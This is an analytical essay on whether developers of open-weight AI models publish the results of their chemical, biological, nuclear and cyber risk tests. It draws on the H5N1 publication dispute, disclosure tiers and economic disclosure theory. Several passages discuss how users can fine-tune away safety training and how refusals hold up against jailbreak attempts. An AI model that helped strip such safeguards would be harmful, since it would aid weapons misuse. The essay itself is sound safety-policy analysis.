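
The announcement covers safety in three short paragraphs. Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, then evaluated it for "the most severe risks" and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement gives only the overall conclusion and doesn't say which weapons the tests covered.

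The report on the original Muse Spark shows that a full account of the open version would need to add, above all, a rating without safeguards. Meta brought the original's "high" rating down partly by monitoring users and deterring those who persisted in dangerous requests, which it can't do once the weights are public. Users may also be able to undo the additional safety training. Meta encourages them to adapt the model for their own purposes, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These tools have many good uses, but a hostile user would need the same ones to undo the safety training.

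Readers would therefore also need to know whether Meta tested an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A high refusal rate in the released version would not substitute for that test.

A full account should also cover the development of new biological agents by well-resourced groups. Meta postponed a full assessment of this danger for the original Muse Spark, which people could use only through Meta's own product. Meta thought the relevant abilities mattered most when a model could work directly with biological design software. Anyone who runs Muse Spark Open can connect it to such software, so that reason for postponing the assessment no longer applies.

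The announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the earlier reports used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Readers need to know whether the definitions of the "thresholds" changed along with the framework's name before they compare the two verdicts.

The timing of a report matters more for an open-weight model. Meta launched the original Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to *Introducing Muse Spark*, and dated the safety report 28 April. If outside experts had found a serious mistake in that report, Meta could still have restricted the model. A developer can't restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights, so a report published after the release can help others prepare but can't change the decision to release it.

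### How common withholding is

The next table classifies seven open-weight releases by weapon type and level. Each entry covers only the document named, because the developer may have published more elsewhere.

| Release and document | Weapon type | Level | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, model card | Chemical and biological | Description | Expert-designed tests, no results |
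| gpt-oss, model card and paper | Biological and cyber | Close to a full account | Scores for an altered copy, with baselines and methods |
| | Chemical | Verdict | Below "High" in the joint category with biology |
| Code World Model, preparedness report | Biological and cyber | Close to a full account | Scores, comparison models and test conditions |
| | Chemical | Scores | One multiple-choice test |
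| Inkling, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* | CBRN and cyber | Verdict | No meaningful added risk, after fine-tuning and outside tests |
| Muse Glimmer, model card | Chemical and biological | Scores | Six benchmarks, but only a verdict from the bottleneck tests |
| | Cyber | Verdict | Inferred from Muse Spark |
| Muse Spark Open, announcement | "Most severe risks" | Verdict | Thresholds met, with results left to other documents |
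| Beam, technical report | Biological | Close to a full account | Scores, baselines and a trial with novices |
| | Chemical and cyber | Scores | Comparisons with other open-weight models |
| | Nuclear and radiological | Scores | Refusals only |

OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss probably come closest to a full account, because Wallace and colleagues explained the weaknesses of their method as well as the results. However, OpenAI has not published the exact scores that would count as "High". The main public statement on chemistry is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which reports that the unaltered model stayed below "High" in the combined biological and chemical category.

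Developers publish more about biology than about chemistry, and almost nothing about nuclear and radiological weapons. For four of the seven releases, the documents listed include scores for at least one type of weapon. Developers in this group usually publish scores from well-known biology tests and withhold some of the results that bear most directly on weapons.

The table can't show how common withholding is among open-weight developers in general. Its seven models come from four American companies, and four of the models are Meta's. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Google and Mistral also make some of the most widely used open-weight models, and a fair estimate would have to cover all these companies' documents for each weapon type.

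In the survey by Casper and colleagues, only the report on gpt-oss included tests of an altered model. This suggests that developers rarely published worst-case tests in 2025. It doesn't show that they commonly withheld results, because those that published none may not have run the tests.

It is easy to confuse three claims: that a reader found no results, that the developer published none, and that the developer did no test. A reader can miss results because developers spread them over model cards, technical papers, blog posts and policy documents, sometimes only in Chinese. Results can also appear late. Meta tested Muse Spark before releasing it, but the model's safety report is dated almost three weeks after the launch.

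Researchers surveying developers can reduce these errors by recording which documents they searched and when, and by sending their findings to the companies for correction, as Reed and colleagues did. If a company replies that it did no test, the researchers can report that. If it doesn't reply, they can report only that they found no published result.

A mention of testing doesn't show that a model is harmless. Readers of the Llama 4 card in April 2025 knew that experts had designed tests for the model, and might have assumed that the results were reassuring. Meta later published scores showing that Llama 4 Maverick did better than human experts on tests of virology, molecular biology and dangerous pathogens.

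## Reasons for withholding results

The usual argument for keeping weapons-risk results private is that publishing them could help an attacker. Developers and evaluators may also want to keep test questions out of training data, obey secrecy laws or protect their own interests. Each reason applies to only some details of a test.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, sometimes just the knowledge that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially dangerous option, even one that is already public. When experts publicly discuss their worst fears, they shorten the search for someone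 who wants to do harm and has countless options to consider.

An expert's model answer to a question about producing a pathogen could be a data hazard. A report that an AI model is unusually good at one stage of an attack is closer to an attention hazard. In both cases, the argument for withholding the detail needs four premises:

1. The detail would help an attacker.
2. The attacker could not easily get it otherwise.
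3. The harm outweighs the value of letting others check the result.
4. No coarser form of the detail would keep most of that value.

If either of the first two premises is false, this argument gives no reason to withhold anything. If only the fourth is false, the developer should publish the coarser form.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. Attackers with too little skill can't understand or apply what they read, while those with enough skill may discover it for themselves. When OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same.

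Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish information because someone else soon will. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want their whole field to make. Critics give much the same answer to developers who justify releasing a model by pointing to existing ones.

### The dispute over H5N1 research

The best-known precedent is a dispute over bird flu research. The H5N1 virus rarely infects humans, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread between humans.

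The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions, and its members agreed unanimously that the public versions should omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. They explained their reasoning in an article that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The conclusions could help governments prepare, because nobody had known before the experiments whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

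According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board could only advise because it had no legal authority over the papers. The journals still delayed publication, and the researchers suspended this kind of work for 60 days.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, who read the full and the redacted papers under strict security. According to the report that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted, some of them doubted the second premise because the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the redacted versions left out. The fourth premise was also doubtful, because laboratories that monitor flu could use the specific mutations to watch for dangerous strains. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to laboratories in many countries while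 keeping them secret. The group agreed that redaction was not a viable option for these two papers.

The US board reconsidered in March, after the researchers revised their papers and supplied more data. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority no longer accepted the first premise, because they thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly deadly to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air. They also worried that secrecy would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

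The minority concluded that the same paper would directly enable misuse. They also thought its benefits were further off than the majority believed, since existing monitoring could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. Both groups wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns as saying that redaction failed partly because no agency was willing to handle that sharing. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012.

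This history is a reason not to leave the decision to one company. Eighteen experts with no product to sell had the full paper and a classified briefing, yet they disagreed about whether the paper would help an attacker. The precedent also gives little support to a developer that withholds its overall result, because the board wanted the public to know the main finding even in December 2011, when it was most concerned about the methods.

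### Which details belong in public

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, proposed dividing the details of biological-risk tests into three tiers by audience. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

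The table applies these tiers to six kinds of detail. The last column is an assessment of the four premises, not the Forum's view.

| Detail | Forum's tier | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1, in full for public tests and in outline for private ones | Weak |
| Verdict | 1, both with and without safeguards | Very weak |
| Method | 1 for the outline, 2 for in-depth methods and for ways of enhancing the model | Strong for some details |
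| Sample questions | 1 if harmless or redacted, otherwise 2 or 3 | Strong for the hazardous parts |
| Full transcripts | Not listed, but hazardous ones would probably fall in 2 or 3 | Strong for correct answers about weapons |
| List of the model's strengths | 2 for detailed analysis, 3 for specific vulnerabilities | Strong if the list is specific |

An attacker can't learn virology from a model's score of 52% on virology questions. At most, they can use the score to choose a model, and other developers' comparisons often show which one to choose already. Reflection AI, for example, published scores on dangerous pathogens for 13 open-weight models. A verdict such as "moderate or lower" is even less useful to an attacker.

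Under the Forum's tiers, results from private tests can also be published in outline. By that standard, Meta could probably have published how many of the bottleneck tasks Muse Glimmer passed, as it had for Muse Spark. The Forum makes an exception for a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat.

"Method" covers both how a test works and how the testers brought out the model's full ability. The second is more sensitive because an attacker could copy it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that countries share an interest in some research on testing for dangerous abilities, but that ways of eliciting more dangerous ones could be sensitive. The Forum puts such techniques in Tier 2, but acknowledges that many experts want them published. It suggests that a public report could instead give the number of hours spent and the general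 approach, such as giving the model tools. Readers could then judge how hard the testers had tried, which is much of what they would learn from the full method.

The Forum is probably too cautious about trials with people. It would share the detailed methods of such trials only within trusted networks, or keep them private. But Hong and colleagues were able to describe their laboratory trial in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, because they had designed it around harmless organisms and tasks that did not form a single procedure.

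Redaction usually works for sample questions. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, bracketed labels replace the pathogen and the laboratory steps, and some give the approximate length of the missing passage. A reader can still see the type of task and that the question is of average difficulty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies, suggests providing made-up examples and explaining how experts wrote and checked the real questions.

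A full transcript of a correct answer to a weapons question contains the dangerous information itself, and an expert's marks add to the danger by confirming which parts are right. Without the marks, a novice could get the same answer from an open-weight model but might not know whether to trust it. Transcripts of hacking exercises on practice machines are much less sensitive, because the weaknesses are often already public.

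A list of the model's strengths can be dangerous for a similar reason. If a report lists the particular steps in making a weapon on which experts found the model's advice reliable, a novice would learn where to use the model and where to look for other help. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a general statement that the model did well in biology.

How much to publish may also depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results should contain little sensitive information. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but the public then learns the least about the most dangerous models.

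### What open weights change

The case for withholding results is stronger for open-weight models in one respect, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. The Forum would keep specific vulnerabilities private until the developer has patched them, or for a set period such as 12 months, but the downloaded copies will be just as vulnerable a year later.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare software flaws with a flaw in physical locks. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because the maker can fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A published weakness in an open-weight model is more like the lock flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than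 in software.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well the refusals of eight open-weight models hold up when users try to get around them. It gives each model an overall grade but reports weapons results only for all eight together. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, expects this to remain the limit. It treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each by the worst realistic harm. For weapons, it considered that the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and that a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back.

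MLCommons also withheld each model's results in every other hazard category because it could not give a proper margin of error. It had used only 24 original requests per category, and its automated grader made too many errors. It plans to publish individual models' results in those categories once it can give a proper margin of error.

Open weights also weaken the case for withholding results, because attackers can test the model themselves. A user who runs hundreds of dangerous questions through a closed model may lose the account, but can test an open-weight model at home for as long as they like. Anyone with modest technical skill can run a public benchmark on it, so withholding those scores doesn't keep attackers from learning them. Withholding could plausibly still work for tests in which experts mark answers to private questions, because a novice can't reproduce those results with the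 weights alone.

Scrutiny is also more valuable for open-weight models. McCaslin and colleagues consider good reporting especially important for these models because the decision to release them is often irreversible. Defenders can't repair a model after its release, but they can still use the results. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA could tighten its screening, and a health ministry could review its stockpiles.

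It is also somewhat inconsistent to publish a model while calling its overall score too dangerous to publish. Developers usually justify an open release by claiming that the model lacks a dangerous ability or adds little to what is already available. A claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability calls for more openness than usual, by the reasoning of the experts the Forum cites. A developer that believed the score would help attackers would have to explain why giving them the model would not. This objection doesn't apply to withholding a detailed list of the model's strengths, because a model with a guide to using it is more dangerous than the model alone.

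OpenAI dealt with this problem by publishing only an outline of its method for altering gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that describing the procedure could inform an adversary. Because they shared only "high-level details", they did not believe this concern outweighed the benefits of transparency. They also kept the weights of the altered models private.

This is a good use of the fourth premise. Readers learned what kinds of training OpenAI had tried, which skills improved and where the method might have fallen short, so they could criticise the study. Attackers gained less, since people had been removing refusals from open-weight models for years. The specialist training data would have helped attackers more, but OpenAI named the types of data without publishing the private sets. However, the reason OpenAI gave covers only the procedure and does not explain why the company has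 never published the scores that would count as "High".

### Test questions in training data

The other reasons for withholding results have little or nothing to do with attackers. The table shows which reasons developers or evaluators have stated publicly and which outsiders have inferred.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping questions out of training data | Stated by OpenAI and by evaluators | Missing questions and answers |
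| Nuclear secrecy | Inferred from the law | Missing technical details about nuclear weapons |
| Contracts | Mostly inferred | Whatever the contract covers |
| Cost | Stated by OpenAI for some comparisons, otherwise inferred | Missing tests more than missing results |
| Trade secrets | Stated in developers' policies | Missing details of training and private tests |
| Liability | Inferred | Missing evidence that the developer knew of a danger |
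| Embarrassment | Inferred | Missing bad results or signs of poor testing |

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so published test questions can easily end up in the training data. A model may then do well because it has seen the answers. Evaluators sometimes put a unique string of characters in a test to detect later whether a model was trained on it, but the AAIMES Network considers it hard to keep any public text out of training sets. A developer can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The network therefore thinks evaluators can substantially reduce the problem only by keeping a large share of each test private.

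Some developers train on test questions deliberately. Wallace and colleagues trained the altered gpt-oss on BioLP-Bench and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP to make it better at biology. This was sensible, because an attacker could do the same, but those tests could no longer show what that copy had learned in general. OpenAI avoided this problem in TroubleshootingBench by using protocols that are not online.

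A model could learn the answers to a test if the questions and answers were published, which is a good reason to keep them private even if they are harmless. This doesn't justify withholding a score, the number of questions or the experts' results, because a model can't learn the answers from any of these.

### Nuclear secrecy

US law treats nuclear information differently from information on other weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of this material to produce energy. Information stays in this category until the government removes it, for instance by declassifying it.

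Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers call this principle "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order temporarily blocking *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts have never fully settled how far the rule binds private citizens, let alone how it applies to text that an AI model writes.

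If a developer tests a model on nuclear weapons design with the government's help, the law may prevent it from publishing the questions, the answers or the errors that experts found. Even a precise score might be sensitive if it showed how close a model had come to a working design. But the law wouldn't normally prevent the developer from saying that it ran the test, and the government could approve a general conclusion for publication.

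Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of the "born secret" rule, although a government can classify particular findings. A developer therefore can't cite nuclear secrecy as a reason for withholding all its CBRN results. The rule also does little to explain why results on radiological devices are missing.

### Contracts and costs

Developers often hire outside evaluators or use tests that belong to someone else, and the contract may limit what either side can publish. The owner of a private test has good reason to want such limits, because a careless report could reveal the test's questions. A developer might also want to approve the evaluator's report. The contracts are seldom public, so outsiders can rarely tell which restrictions apply.

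Contracts matter less once the weights are available, since an evaluator can download the model without the developer's permission. Under the rules of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the developers of the eight open-weight models could have refused publication only if their licences had prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did.

Testing can be expensive, especially when it involves retraining a model or watching novices in a laboratory for weeks. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to retrain every model in their comparison. A small developer with less money than OpenAI might not retrain even its own models.

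But cost is a much weaker explanation for withholding a result than for skipping a test, because publishing a score takes little work once a developer has it. McCaslin and colleagues drafted their own example entries for a model report and found that a few sentences were often enough. Sharing more than that takes more work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that giving outside evaluators a company's internal results increases the company's workload and the risk of a leak. Developers also write many model reports in a hurry before a launch, so a missing detail may be an oversight.

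### Competition, liability and embarrassment

Developers openly cite commercial secrecy. Meta's policy allows it to redact trade secrets from its reports. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes even information for governments subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The assessment found no commitment in that policy to share evaluation reports with the public, and gave it 50% for sharing results.

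Bostrom also counts the loss of intellectual property as an information hazard, but it harms the company, not the public. This concern is a legitimate reason to withhold training data and expensive private tests, but a much weaker reason to withhold an open-weight model's scores on public benchmarks, because any competitor can download the model and run the benchmarks itself.

Liability is a more speculative motive. If someone misused a model, a published warning about its abilities could help the victims show that the developer had known of the danger. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought developers needed some legal protection before they would share such information. Without it, developers "may have strong reasons to suppress information". Withholding results would protect a developer only partly, because a court could order it to hand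 over internal records.

Critics also suspect that some companies hide results that would look bad. McCaslin and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases are not evidence that any particular AI developer has concealed results.

Which details are missing can help distinguish these motives. A developer worried about attackers would remove pathogen names and laboratory steps, but would have no such reason to omit the number of questions, the margin of error or the scores of human experts. The Forum wants developers to publish human baselines. When a report lacks these figures, haste or embarrassment is a more likely explanation than concern about misuse.

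Developers could make their reasons easier to check without revealing what they withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a written justification for each restriction. It would have to state:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would be enough
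- who may see the material in the meantime
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

The committee would have to refuse a restriction if any part of the request were missing. A public log would record what kind of material was withheld, who had approved withholding it and when the decision was due for review, and others could challenge the decision. The review date would be particularly useful for open-weight models. A list of one model's strengths may be worth hiding when nothing better is available to download, but much less so a year later, when attackers can get a stronger model.

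## What can be inferred when results are withheld

Developers rarely explain why a result is missing, so readers often have to interpret its absence themselves. In the 1980s, economists studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Their theory of voluntary disclosure describes when buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

### Why silence can be bad news

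Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty. If it held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement, so he does best by telling them everything.

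The same logic applies in rounds. Suppose five developers have each tested one model, and the models' danger levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Readers know these five values but not which model has which. Until someone publishes, readers assume that every model has the average level, 3.

1. The developers of models 1 and 2 publish, because the truth makes their models look safer than average.
2. The three remaining models now average 4, so the developer of model 3 publishes.
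3. The last two average 4.5, so the developer of model 4 publishes.
4. Only the most dangerous model is left, and readers can tell how dangerous it is although its developer has published nothing.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. His proof requires that the buyer can check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", which readers of a model report can't do.

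Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every omitted result is no better than the worst one reported. A launch announcement with a handful of scores deserves similar suspicion, although a virology score and a hacking score can't be ranked against each other as simply as the data in Milgrom's model, which are all of the same kind.

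### When publishing has a cost

Grossman acknowledges that his result fails when disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983 by adding a fixed cost of disclosure. Only sellers with good enough news then disclose it, and the higher the cost, the better the news has to be (summarised in Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

In the example with five models, suppose publishing is burdensome enough that a developer does it only if it makes its model look more than 0.6 points less dangerous. The first three developers still publish. The fourth stays silent because publishing would lower its model's apparent danger only from 4.5 to 4. If the threshold is 1.2 points, the third developer stays silent too. Silence is still a bad sign, but readers can no longer tell a middling model from the worst one.

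The risks of publishing weapons-risk test results include spreading hazardous information and revealing trade secrets, but both risks are usually small for an overall score. Such risks are therefore a poor explanation for a missing score, especially one from a public benchmark.

Publishing results may also do more harm when the model is dangerous, because its correct answers would help an attacker more. A developer could then have a good reason to withhold the results, and readers would still be right to take their absence as a sign of danger. The theory doesn't imply that a developer who withholds results has behaved badly.

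Richarson also cites Verrecchia's later finding that sellers are more likely to disclose information when it is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. A withheld result from a large, careful test is therefore a worse sign than one from a small pilot with a wide margin of error.

### When there may be no result

Milgrom suggested, but did not study, the case of a salesman whose buyers can't tell how much data he has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the related question of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. In the better known of his two explanations, investors don't know whether the managers have any information. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news, so the unravelling stops.

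Dye's theory fits model releases well, because some developers may not test for weapons risks and an outsider can hardly prove that a test took place. But a developer that mentions a test without giving results, as Meta did for Llama 4, has revealed that it has results. By Dye's reasoning, readers should be more suspicious of that developer than of one that never mentioned testing. The theory doesn't consider that a developer that tests at all may be more careful in general, which would be a reason for less suspicion.

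Dye's explanation also suggests an unwelcome incentive not to test. If readers are lenient towards developers that may not have tested, a developer that expects a bad result can skip the test and have no result to hide.

Outsiders sometimes learn later that a result was withheld. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors discover bad news for themselves. Managers may then release information showing that the news is less bad than investors feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. An AI developer would likewise reveal that it had withheld a result if it answered an outsider's alarming test with a milder result of its own, dated before the model's release.

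### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 open-weight models, 20 are above a capability threshold and 80 are below it. Their developers have tested all 100, but publish scores for only 48 of the models below the threshold (60%) and two of those above it (10%).

That leaves 50 models without published scores, 32 below the threshold and 18 above it. The probability that a given model is above the threshold is 20% before a reader looks for its score, and rises to 36% (18 out of 50) if the reader finds that the developer published none.

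The general formula is easiest to write with odds, the probability that a model is above the threshold divided by the probability that it is below:

odds after silence = odds before × (share of models above the threshold without scores ÷ share of models below it without scores)

Here the updated odds are 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.4) = 0.5625, or a probability of 36%. A withheld result multiplies the odds by 2.25 whatever the reader's starting estimate. A reader who started at 2% because the model was small and weak would end at about 4%, while one who started at 60% would end at 77%. For a very capable model, what the reader already knows about similar models can therefore matter more than the missing score.

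The next table keeps the starting probability at 20% and changes the publication rates.

| Developers' practice | Published, below threshold | Published, above threshold | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish mostly reassuring scores | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Publish few scores of any kind | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Publish at the same rate whatever the score | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Withhold everything | 0% | 0% | 20% |
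| Publish mostly alarming scores | 30% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Promise to publish, but sometimes break the promise | 98% | 50% | 86% |

Nobody knows how often developers publish reassuring results and how often they publish alarming ones. To estimate these rates, a researcher would have to find out how dangerous the models without published scores are. A reader who knows only that developers publish reassuring results more often can infer that a missing result raises the probability that a model is dangerous, but not by how much.

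It is not quite certain that silence even suggests higher risk. The theory assumes that everyone agrees which results are good, but a high biology score may attract pharmaceutical companies while it worries a government. Reflection AI, for example, published Beam's score on dangerous pathogens even though it was the highest in its comparison. If many developers like to advertise such scores, silence could be mildly reassuring, as in the fifth row.

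A missing score may also mean that the developer didn't test the model. Suppose half of the 100 models went untested, regardless of how dangerous they were, and developers published results for the other half at the original rates. Then 75 models would have no scores, and 19 of them would be above the threshold, so a missing score would raise the probability that a model is above the threshold only to about 25%. If the reader knew that the developer had tested the model, the probability would still be 36%.

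### Rules set before the test

If every developer follows a fixed rule to withhold all such results, a missing score leaves the probability at 20%, because dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to lack one. The same is true of any rule that doesn't depend on the result, such as one that covers biology but not chemistry. Readers learn nothing about a model from a score withheld under such a rule, and have no reason to suspect the developer for following it.

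A developer can get the same protection while telling readers more if it commits, for every model, to publishing the overall score and verdict and withholding the hazardous questions and transcripts. Missing transcripts would then not be a sign of a bad result.

Even when a developer announces its publication rule in advance, readers can infer withheld results if the rule depends on them. For example, if a developer says it will publish scores only for models below the threshold, readers will know that any tested model without a score has crossed it. Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum favour a similar approach, which can keep the details of a dangerous ability private but still reveals that the model has one.

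A rule of withholding everything is also hard to sustain, because a developer with a very reassuring score gains by breaking it. Once a few developers do so, the unravelling starts again. A developer that has promised to publish is tempted to break its promise when the score is bad, but readers can see that the promised result is missing, which is why silence is so damaging in the last row of the table. For the promise to work, the developer has to name the tests, the models and the publication date before it has any results. Otherwise it can claim that a bad result fell outside the promise.

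The timing of the disclosure decision matters for outside reviews too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes disclosure options ranging from complete secrecy to detailed, continuing reports. It warns that revealing only that a review took place gives outsiders no information about the findings. This is correct if the developer and the reviewers agreed on the level of disclosure beforehand. If the developer chose it after reading the findings, a bare announcement would suggest that they were bad. For fuller reports, the paper suggests that developers could have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions while the reviewers keep editorial control. That would make it harder for a developer to publish only the favourable parts.

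*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation that researchers could use to study whether companies would keep such promises. The possible uses it lists include studying audits of voluntary safety commitments, where a developer might promise too much, promise too little or commit itself credibly, and studying rules that expose developers' internal test results. The paper does not report results for either use.

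### What a bare verdict adds

Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient can't check this, because "best" has no definite meaning. He argues that buyers should treat a claim the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A verdict of "low risk" has the same weakness when the developer sets its own threshold and doesn't publish the scores that would cross it.

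A "low risk" verdict is less informative when more developers would give it falsely. In the worked example, suppose that the developers of all 80 models below the threshold announce "low risk". If the developers of the other 20 all do the same, the probability that a model with this verdict is above the threshold stays at 20%. If half of them do, it falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%. If only two do, it falls to about 2%.

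A developer that cared only about money would give a false verdict if the gain exceeded the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If a false verdict were worth $10 million and exposure would cost $50 million, lying would be unprofitable once the chance of discovery was above 20%. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, which should make discovery more likely, but this deters false verdicts only if someone does the checking and exposure carries a penalty. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model of developers, regulators, users and commentators, in which commentators can investigate developers' claims.

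Vague wording makes a false verdict harder to expose. If a developer says its model scored below 30% on a named virology test, even after fine-tuning, another laboratory could refute the claim. If the developer says only that the risk is "moderate or lower", it can reply to almost any outside result that its own threshold was higher. Penalties for lying also don't prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that tested its model badly may sincerely believe a false verdict.

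Grossman suggests that when quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty based on something buyers can observe. A lawyer can't easily prove that he is good, but he can agree to charge much less if he loses the case. In Grossman's model, a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that his product is poor.

A developer could similarly accept liability for any attack its model assisted. This would be a weak guarantee, because such attacks are rare and hard to trace to one model, and the damage could exceed the company's assets. A more practical guarantee would be a promise to pay a fixed sum if an independent laboratory found that the model scored above the developer's stated limit.

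### Whether anyone acts on silence

In Grossman's model, a seller who stays silent loses money because suspicious buyers pay less. Open-weight models are usually free to download, and most of the people a weapon would harm have no part in choosing the model. A programmer who wants coding help has little reason to care whether the model can answer virology questions, and a hostile user may prefer one that looks dangerous. Pressure to publish would therefore have to come from governments, investors or large customers.

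Readers may also not notice that a result is missing. Grossman thinks a general duty to disclose can be useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with a house that could have many different defects. Similarly, someone who has never heard of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test won't notice that a model report leaves it out.

Milgrom's model allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses this as unnatural because a buyer who received precise and relevant information would use it. But the outcome may describe AI model reports that few users read. A developer that expects nobody to look for a score has little reason to publish even a reassuring one, so its silence is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

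## Repeating the tests on released weights

Even if a developer withholds its own results for an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run a public benchmark and compare the score with what the developer claims.

An outside test can show whether a developer's conclusion is right. If a company says its model is no better at hacking than the open-weight models already available, another laboratory can check by giving them all the same tasks. But the results won't show whether the company tested the model before release, or how well, because a company may be right that its model is harmless without having tested it, or wrong after testing carefully.

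Precise scores are a partial exception. If a developer reports a score to a decimal place and an outsider gets nearly the same number, the developer very probably ran the test, since it could hardly have guessed the result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's science score for V4. It did this mainly to check that it had set up the models correctly. Neither test has much to do with weapons, and Z.ai had published no cyber or safeguard results that CAISI could check.

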